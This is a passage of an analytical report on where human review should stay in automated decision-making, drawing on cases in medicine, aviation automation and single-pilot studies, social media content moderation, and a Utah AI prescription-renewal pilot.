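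### Which reasons last, and where clinicians disagree

| Task | Why keep a person? | What would remove the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a screening image | Performance | A randomised trial in which scans that nobody reads lead to no unacceptable rise in interval cancers, followed by local monitoring |
| Diagnosing | Performance | Evidence from real patients that clinicians no longer improve on the software, including in rare cases |
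| Choosing treatment | Performance for predicting results; standing for the patient's own choice | Better predictions would remove only the doctor's part |
| Obtaining consent | Standing for the patient's agreement; performance for the explanation | Software that explains the options and checks understanding better than clinicians do |
| Telling the patient | Standing for serious news, if the patient wants a person | Nothing, unless the patient would rather not have one |
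| Refusing payment | Performance for applying the rules; standing for someone to answer to the patient | Accurate software would remove the need to check every refusal, but not the need for someone with the power to reverse one |

Doctors disagree most about reading images, where the performance-based reason is clearest. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) describes two radiologists at the University of Pennsylvania, William Boonn and Woojin Kim, who want AI to take over their paperwork and leave the images to people, and who have started a company to do this. Blackstone, also a doctor, replies that "paperwork never missed a cancer", and that AI should help where the errors occur. Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with AI support, which supports her point, but this isn't evidence for leaving radiologists out.

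Patients may be more cautious than either side. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously. Successful trials may reduce that caution. Nash and colleagues propose labelling AI-written reports and letting patients opt out of them, so anyone who still wanted a radiologist could have one.

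## Applying the criteria in aviation

An airliner's autopilot usually takes over within minutes of take-off and flies until shortly before landing. One pilot, the pilot flying, sets the autopilot's course, height and speed and checks that it follows them. The other, the pilot monitoring, normally handles the radio and checks the first pilot's settings. Together they compare fuel and position with the plan, steer around storms, and keep track of airports where they could land in an emergency. They are on the loop for the autopilot's steering but in the loop for a change of destination, which they must enter themselves.

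The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in Paris in 1914, and airlines began to use autopilots in the 1930s. Aviation is therefore the oldest large test of people supervising machines. It is also unusually well documented, because investigators recover flight recorders after crashes and publish their findings. Flying has become much safer since, although better engines, radar and training also helped.

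A mistake can kill hundreds of people, but passengers have little reason to care whether a person or a machine holds the altitude. The case for keeping pilots therefore rests on safety and on who is accountable for the flight.

### One pilot at the controls

Airlines already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Manufacturers want to extend this practice, and Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations". One pilot would rest during part of the cruise while the other flew alone, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Long flights now carry extra pilots so the crew can rest, and this plan could let airlines carry fewer. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight.

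EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of whether either arrangement could be as safe as flying with two pilots. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the first, in which one pilot rests while the other flies. They listed what two pilots do in situations ranging from a routine radio call to a hijacking, then considered how each situation would be handled with one pilot resting. They used earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the other, in an A350 simulator, examined emergencies and system failures. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and catch up.

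Illness is the most obvious hazard. A pilot suddenly becomes medically incapacitated less than once in a million flight hours, according to the companion study of flights with one pilot throughout (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*). Subtler problems are far more common, and pilots who answered the survey had noticed one in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a lone pilot would be impaired in about one 150-minute period in 200. The survey didn't define these problems, and the answers probably include severe tiredness. But even at a tenth of that rate, they would happen regularly at a large airline.

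A second pilot is good at detecting such problems, but it can take time. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a second pilot. Sunglasses and changing light may confuse eye trackers, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors on their bodies. Software can't treat inactivity as a warning, because healthy pilots may have nothing to do for long stretches of the cruise. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes but might miss confusion, and cargo flights have no flight attendants.

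The second pilot can also take over if the first is incapacitated. In the 1980s, American investigators recorded 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. In 32 cases on charter and other on-demand flights, 32 people died, all on flights with one pilot.

Letting one pilot sleep can make the other more tired. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilot who has just woken may be groggy for up to 35 minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. The experiment found no sign that this made crews worse at handling an engine fire, but it had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Grogginess would be much more dangerous during a sudden loss of cabin pressure.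 At 35,000 feet, people without oxygen can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, so the resting pilot might have 15 seconds to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In the A350 experiment, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport while handling a passenger's medical emergency. The crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could check them all.

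The last hazard is that the lone pilot may be unable to wait until the 150-minute period ends to use the toilet, which could leave nobody fully alert at the controls. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot in the cruise is as safe as flying with two. EASA adds that this finding takes current cockpits as its reference and holds "within the limits of the research". The study didn't show that flying with one pilot must be dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would replace the second pilot, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those systems work. EASA expects the companies that want to remove the second pilot to prove that it's safe, and they have not done so.

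Having one pilot for the whole flight would be even harder. If that pilot collapsed near the ground, there would be no time to fetch anyone, so the aircraft would have to be able to choose an airport and land by itself. The pilot would then spend most of the flight watching an aircraft that could fly itself, while staying ready for a rare and difficult decision, which is an extreme case of the irony of automation.

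### Unions, manufacturers and the timetable

*Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a 2025 paper by international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. The study supports only the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown that it can. The paper also argues that new pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones. Better sensors would not replace that training, though airlines might find other ways to provide it.

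Both sides have something to gain. The unions' members have jobs to protect, and the unions say the manufacturers' real aim is to cut labour costs. According to *RCO Update*, an article by Francis (2025) for the American pilots' union ALPA, Airbus has presented its plan as a way to reduce fatigue. The union replies that airlines should give pilots better rest instead. Rutten and colleagues don't currently expect the plan to save airlines money, because they assume regulators will keep the existing limits on pilots' working hours.

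EASA no longer has a date for deciding on reduced-crew operations. In January 2025 it moved its target from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the task, which now concerns "smart cockpits", as on hold. EASA wants to test new cockpit technology with two pilots before it considers removing one. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots on every flight deck (*Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

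In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, small jets built for a crew of two. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. A regulator that lets airlines remove a pilot will also have to check that they keep to its conditions, though these older jets are weak evidence of how a future Airbus cockpit would perform.

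### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Air France flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009 even though two pilots were at the controls. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall (a loss of much of the wings' lift).

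The aircraft was still flying normally, and the crew mainly needed to keep it level. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but couldn't work out what was happening. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

French investigators found that the co-pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected it, then started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm. Much of the press blamed the pilots, which made them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

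On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation overrode the pilots. A system called MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control, and 189 people died.

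Boeing then reminded airlines how to switch off the motor that moved the tail. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off after another sensor failed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

| | Air France 447 | Boeing 737 MAX |
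|---|---|---|
| Position | The crew were monitoring the autopilot and suddenly had to fly by hand | The crew were flying by hand while an automatic system worked against them |
| Information | Speed readings were unreliable, and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled | Boeing had not told the first crew about MCAS, and the alarms in both crashes did not identify the cause |
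| Authority | The crew had full control but lacked the practice to use it | The crew could switch off the motor, but only if they recognised the problem in time |

More authority would not have helped the Air France crew. The Lion Air crew had the authority to stop MCAS, but Boeing had not given them the information they needed to do so. The day before, a different crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit had flown the same aircraft, switched off the trim motor and landed safely.

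Boeing assumed that pilots would react to this kind of fault within about four seconds. Its simulator tests left out the other alarms a failed sensor would set off, so Boeing relied on pilots to catch the fault without having measured how often they would do so under realistic conditions. When the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required changes to the software and the training. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once each time they show the nose too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

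### Letting the machine act

Fighter pilots sometimes crash because they lose consciousness in a tight turn or focus on a target and don't notice the ground. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16s. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

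In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his jet went into a dive. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out while his instructor, in another aircraft, was calling on him to recover. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least a dozen pilots.

The system can't depend on a pilot's approval, since an unconscious pilot can't give it and a distracted one may not have time. But if the system took over unnecessarily, it could spoil a mission or lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore made it wait until almost the last moment, later than an alert pilot would normally pull up. A conscious pilot can also override it.

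Collision avoidance gives the machine authority in a different way. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. The air traffic controller was working alone at two screens, and part of his warning system was out of service for maintenance. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their aircraft's collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, while the cargo jet's instructed its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed its system's instruction, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

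The following year, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it clear that pilots must follow the system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends, which works only if both crews comply. Even a pilot with sound judgement can undo this coordination by acting on out-of-date instructions. Pilots who fly the manoeuvre by hand are in the loop, but the rule leaves them little room for judgement. On some newer aircraft, the autopilot flies it. Rutten and colleagues assumed that any airliner approved for one pilot in the cruise would have this feature.

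Airliners have been able to land automatically in fog since the 1960s, but the crew has to choose the runway and set up the approach. Garmin's Autoland, a system for smaller aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there, update controllers, land and stop without a pilot's help. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot seems unable to fly.

Autoland made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They were conscious and could have switched it off. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They watched it fly the aircraft to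 an airport near Denver, ready to take over if it went wrong.

One landing can't establish how reliable the system is, but in this case it helped pilots who were not incapacitated by flying the aircraft while they dealt with an unexplained fault. The operator noted as a drawback that the pilots could only leave the whole system on or switch it all off. Meanwhile, controllers received an incorrect automatic radio message that the pilot was incapacitated. They would have had better information if the pilots could have corrected the message without taking back control.

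### EASA's levels of AI

All these systems follow rules that engineers wrote. Systems that learn from data are harder to check, because their behaviour depends on the examples used to train them. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship to the person using them. The last column of the table gives the person's approximate position.

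| Level | What the AI system does | Person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Not part of the system's work |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | In the loop |
| 2 | Works with a person, and decides or acts under that person's oversight | Usually on the loop |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | On the loop, or setting limits in advance |

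The levels describe how much the machine does, not how dangerous it is. A Level 1 system that suggests the wrong airport to a tired pilot could do more harm than a Level 3 system that moves baggage.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to public comments in September 2026. EASA plans to finish the general rules in 2027, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, it released draft guidance on Level 3 systems, where the person may be in another place or "not present during the operation". The guidance explores what evidence such systems would need, but it doesn't permit airlines to fly without pilots.

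EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong, and who remains responsible when a system acts largely alone. Both are good questions about cockpit software whose makers claim it keeps the pilot in charge. One finalist in an EASA competition, described by Ryan, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify what they don't know. It might have helped the lone pilot in the A350 experiment choose an airport. It could also make a wrong choice look well considered, so its makers would need to test whether pilots catch its mistakes.

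### Which tasks stay with a pilot

Reaction time is a reason to let the machine act in the last seconds before a collision, and also a reason to keep both pilots at the controls near the ground. If one pilot collapses during landing, the other can take over in time only if they are already in the next seat rather than resting in a bunk. The second pilot would no longer be needed for this purpose if the aircraft could detect the incapacitation and land as reliably as that pilot can. Autoland offers part of that ability in small aircraft, but the study found no incapacitation detector good enough for airliners.

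Rare events are the main reason to keep pilots in charge of diversions, unexplained smoke and faults that designers did not foresee. Better machines could remove this reason too, but proving that they had would take a long time. Suppose that one airline flight in 5 million ends in a fatal accident. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft without pilots was at least that safe, an airline would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident. At 5,000 flights a day, that would take more than eight years. Simulators can shorten the testing, but only for emergencies that somebody thinks to simulate. Until that proof exists, pilots also need regular practice at flying by hand, or they may be no better prepared than the crew of Air France 447.

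Responsibility is the reason most likely to last. Under international rules, the captain has final authority over the aircraft. A person must be able to answer for a decision to fly on with a sick passenger or to land with little fuel left, but that person need not be in the cockpit. An airline could give a manager on the ground the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the result, if the radio link was reliable and the manager had time to act. The people who designed and approved a system like MCAS should answer for it, because the pilots never had a fair chance to understand it.

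## Applying the criteria in content moderation

An airline crew makes a few important decisions on each flight and usually has time to discuss them. A large social media company makes millions of decisions a day about what people may post, and most of them matter little to anyone except the person who wrote the post. This work, called content moderation, usually has up to five steps:

1. *Detection.* Software or another user flags a post that may break the law or the platform's rules.
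2. *Removal or ranking.* The platform leaves the post up, removes it, or ranks it lower so that fewer people see it.
3. *Account penalty.* The platform may also penalise the user, with anything from a warning (often called a strike) to a permanent ban.
4. *Appeal.* The user asks the platform to reconsider.
5. *Report to the police.* If a post seems to show a serious crime, such as the sexual abuse of a child, the platform may report the user.

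### Too many decisions to approve

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contains about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. Of these, 43% concern fully automated decisions. If a person spent one minute on each of the 21 million daily decisions, the platforms would need about 44,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

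Many of these decisions have little to do with speech. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a breakdown of the same data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Some of the other 57% of decisions were partly automated.

The total excludes posts that a platform checks and leaves up, which a person approving every decision would also have to review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. At ten seconds each, 200 billion pieces would take more than a million full-time reviewers. Platforms therefore have to let software make most decisions and must choose where their reviewers are most useful.

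Meta reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post, but 0.1% of 200 billion items is 200 million. The figure also doesn't measure what share of removals are wrong. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, which is the kind of fault that is easiest to spot in the totals.

### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

YouTube's software normally flags videos and sends them to human reviewers, who clear millions of them each quarter. In 2020 the pandemic kept most reviewers at home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either remove fewer videos or let software remove videos that nobody had checked. It chose the second option and deliberately accepted less accurate enforcement on violent extremism and child safety. The table combines YouTube's figures with those in Tubefilter's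 *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
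| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but successful appeals rose from about 0.7% of removals in the first quarter to 1.4% in the second. The true share of wrongful removals was probably higher, since most people don't appeal.

We can't tell from these figures how much the reviewers had contributed, because YouTube also set its software to remove videos more readily. With a higher threshold for removal, the software might have made fewer mistakes but missed more harmful videos. The change also had benefits. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that more than 70% of the removed videos had fewer than ten views, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). A human reviewer might have reached them only after many more people had watched.

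YouTube limited the damage by treating penalties differently from removals. If no person had reviewed a video, YouTube gave the user a strike only if it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. By September it was bringing back more human review, and it sent returning reviewers to the areas where they could have the most impact.

### Replacing reviewers with language models

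Moderation software has improved much since 2020. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once each consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. By June, large language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. In August 2025, TikTok put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk and said that automation already handled more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules.

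In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. For adult sexual solicitation, they found twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Given these results, having a person check each removal would probably make moderation worse.

The most serious complaints concern banned accounts. In 2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had banned people after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. In March 2026 Meta told Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband to nearly a million followers, that she had broken its rules on fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her that she could not request another review. iFeng's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article, adds that more than 60,000 people had signed a petition whose demands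 included human review of appeals.

A Meta spokesman replied that older AI tools, not the new models, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. These cases therefore can't show whether language models make worse decisions than people, but they do show that an appeal is of little use if the user can't find out what the accusation is based on. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, has "due process concerns" about how Meta handles bans.

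Letting software settle account problems also creates a security risk. In May 2026 hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, including the one that Barack Obama's White House had used. A human support worker can also be tricked, but someone would probably notice before the worker repeated the mistake that many times.

### Where to put the reviewers

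The cost of an error varies much more between the steps than the software's accuracy does.

| Decision | What happens if the software is wrong | Position for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Removing spam | The platform can restore the post, usually with little harm done | Later review of a sample |
| Ranking a post lower | The user loses readers and may never find out | Later review of a sample that the platform picks, since few users will know to appeal |
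| Restricting a campaign during an election | The platform can restore the account, but perhaps too late | Live monitoring, with review within minutes or hours |
| Banning an account permanently | The user may lose a business, contacts and years of photographs | Approval before the ban becomes final |
| Reporting someone for child abuse | An innocent person may face a police investigation | Approval, unless a child may be in immediate danger |

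Election cases show that a decision should count as reversible only if it can be reversed in time. On 17 October 2026, Meta's software suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta said its automatic protections had wrongly reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts in bursts. Restoring the account could not make up for the time lost that day. In Brazil, after President Lula's campaign complained of restrictions, Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, Wallace reports. Staff can do this for a few campaigns, but not for every user who cares about an election.

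There are too many permanent bans for a person to approve each one. In 2025 Meta took down 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres, and leaving them active until someone had reviewed each one would have helped the scammers. The software could suspend such accounts at once, and an investigator could then approve the permanent removal of a whole network. An individual with a long history on the platform should get a separate decision.

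Reports of child sexual exploitation are few enough for people to check. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025. At one minute each, checking them would take about 43,000 hours, or about 90 people working full-time for the quarter. Meta has said that people will keep a key role in reports to law enforcement and in appeals against account bans.

A quick human review may not be enough. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures. Google closed his account and reported him, then refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him, the New York Times reported in 2022. Google's process included human review, but a reviewer who sees only the picture can't know why someone took it. Before closing an account permanently, a platform could let the user explain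 and have a second person consider the explanation.

### Whether appeals to a person change anything

Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms, except small ones, to let users complain about a moderation decision for at least six months after it is made. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means". The Act doesn't say how much thought the staff must give each case, so their review could be nominal.

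Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Spending two minutes on each appeal would have taken about 940 reviewers a day across all the platforms, so a real human check of appeals is affordable.

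The 30% doesn't measure how much the human reviewers contributed, since a second automated check might have caught the same mistakes. A platform could find out by having a model and a person decide the same sample of appeals separately, then asking a panel of experts to judge the cases where the two disagree.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 decisions where it could see the content. It disagreed somewhat more often when the platform had left a post up (63%) than when the platform had removed one (52%). People who pursue a dispute this far probably have better cases than most, so these aren't error rates for moderation as a whole.

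In another 7,378 decisions, or 72% of the total, the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. These decisions may do little for users, because the centre's decisions aren't binding and platforms don't consistently report whether they follow them. Banned users fared worst, because the centre received the content it needed to decide fewer than 150 of their more than 5,000 eligible disputes. It overturned 35% of the bans it could review. The centre's reviewers have the time and independence needed for a good check, but platforms often withhold the evidence.

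### Files that no employee has opened

In the United States, whether a company's employee has looked at a file can determine whether the police need a warrant to open it. When a Google reviewer confirms that an image or video shows child sexual abuse, Google stores its *hash*, a string of characters that software calculates from the file and can use to recognize copies. If another user uploads a file with a matching hash, the software can report it without anyone looking at it. The report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whose computers can pass it to the police automatically. A detective may then be the first person to open that user's file.

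The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a government search, but it doesn't restrict private companies. Police may therefore repeat a company's search, as long as they learn nothing significant that the company hadn't. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company that matches a file's hash has searched the file in this sense.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in 2021 that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that no Google employee had viewed. An officer learned new and critical information by opening them, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Wilson* (2021). The San Diego unit that handled the case now obtains a warrant when the company hasn't viewed the images, Techdirt (2021) reported. The Second Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *United States v. Maher* in 2024, as did the Fourth in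 *United States v. Lowers* in March 2026. In *Lowers*, a Google employee had viewed 31 of the 156 reported images, and the other 125 were only matches, according to the trial court's decision.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits hold that police need no warrant after an exact match, because matching is almost perfectly accurate. The Eleventh joined them in July 2026, reasoning that the computer merely saved one person from confirming what another had already concluded (quoted in the legal blog post *CA11*). Wisconsin's Supreme Court also sided with the police in January 2026, in a case about a file on Snapchat (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope*, 2026).

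The courts that require no warrant treat human review of the file as a performance-based safeguard, which a sufficiently accurate match can replace. The other courts compare the file to a sealed envelope, whose owner keeps a right to privacy however sure the police are of its contents. That right is a standing reason for a human decision, but a judge can make the decision by ruling on a warrant, so no one at Google has to open the file. If an employee does open it, that can weaken the user's legal protection, because the police can then open the file without asking a judge.

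Google's video-matching software also flags inexact matches, including altered copies and videos that contain only part of a known one. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and they declined to decide whether to accept one themselves. They upheld Johnson's conviction because the detective had later relied in good faith on a magistrate judge's statement that he didn't need a warrant. Maher and Lowers also failed to get the evidence against them excluded. A defendant may therefore show that the police needed a warrant and still go to prison. In October 2026 another defendant asked the Supreme Court to decide whether accepting a company's terms of service lets the government search a user's files without a warrant (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Blocker v. United States* (2026)).

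### The harm to moderators

Moderators who check the worst material may watch killings, torture and child abuse for hours a day. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. More than 10,000 current and former moderators were eligible for at least $1,000 each, and those with a diagnosis could receive more. In 2022 YouTube agreed to pay $4.3 million to settle a similar case.

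In Kenya, a psychiatrist assessed 144 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and its contractor, and diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered for assessment as part of their lawsuit, so the result doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators generally. In a broader survey of 213 moderators, Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter. Reported distress was higher among those who saw distressing material more often, although a survey at a single point in time can't prove that the material caused it.

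A decision about whether to have a person review content should take into account this harm as well as the moderator's wages. A company that pays a contractor by the hour may never count it. Better software doesn't make a given video less harmful to watch, so protecting moderators will remain a reason to automate this work wherever a machine does it about as well. Hash matching also protects moderators, because after one person identifies an abusive image, software can detect later copies without others having to see them.

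Replacing moderators with AI has its own drawbacks. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the technology writer Charles Arthur, who observes that people disapprove when moderators are traumatised, then complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI replaces them. Heer replies that both problems also result from Meta's decision to build platforms too large to manage.

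### Language, satire and local politics

A moderator in Nairobi may recognise a slang word for an ethnic group, or know that a threatening phrase is a line from a popular song. Before 2026, Meta's systems covered about 80 languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt quickly to regional code words, emoji and slang. No company could hire reviewers with that range, and without a language model, many smaller languages may realistically get no competent review.

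Some Meta employees are less satisfied with the results. They told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often wrongly remove posts (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also described "skeleton teams" that had lost up to two-thirds of their staff, which makes mistakes harder to correct. These employees may be more critical because their colleagues lost their jobs, but they also see cases that outsiders don't.

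Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide large differences between groups of posts. Suppose the models make 20% fewer mistakes than people on 95% of posts and 120% more on the remaining 5%. If people make mistakes equally often in both groups, the models make 13% fewer overall, the improvement Meta reports. Platforms should therefore publish error rates for each language and type of content. In October 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that platforms had disclosed little about how they test these systems, Wallace reports.

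A small translation error can reverse the meaning of a political comment. During Brazil's election, Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio, future president". The Portuguese words, *presidiário* and *presidente*, look alike. Better models should make fewer such errors. Satire can be harder, because a reader may need to know who posted it and what has just happened locally. A model could use these facts if the platform supplied them, so the difficulty is a performance-based reason for keeping people in the decision. That reason may no longer apply to many posts in widely spoken languages.

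Platforms will still need people to supply and check this local knowledge. Meta trains its moderation model on the decisions of human moderators, but it employs fewer and fewer moderators (RedUSERS, *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA*, 2026). If a new insult spreads during an election in Kenya and no Kenyan reviews a sample of posts, the model may misread the insult for weeks while its measured accuracy stays the same.

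A platform can largely protect its moderators and still use their local knowledge by letting software handle most of the gruesome images and giving people the jokes, slogans and political arguments, which are less likely to traumatise them. Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher, said in 2020 that AI had become good at detecting violent and sexual images but struggled with material such as a rambling three-hour conspiracy video. People will still have to look at some war footage, which may be both propaganda and evidence of a crime, and some new images of child abuse that match no known file. Platforms should give the moderators who do this work short shifts, counselling and the right to stop.

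## Removing a person in stages

When YouTube sent its reviewers home in 2020, software took over much of their work almost at once, and within months the company was bringing reviewers back. An organisation that has time to plan can withdraw people gradually. At first, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. Later, a person reviews every decision after it takes effect. Finally, the person reviews only a sample. Each stage provides evidence about whether the next would be safe, while somebody can still prevent or repair much of the harm from bad decisions.

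This method is appropriate only when a person is kept for performance reasons. If a family has a right to a human decision, no number of correct automated decisions would justify taking that right away.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah launched the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, which also offers video visits with doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for companies that want to test AI, and did so for Doctronic on condition that the company follow an agreed safety plan.

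The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change the treatment.

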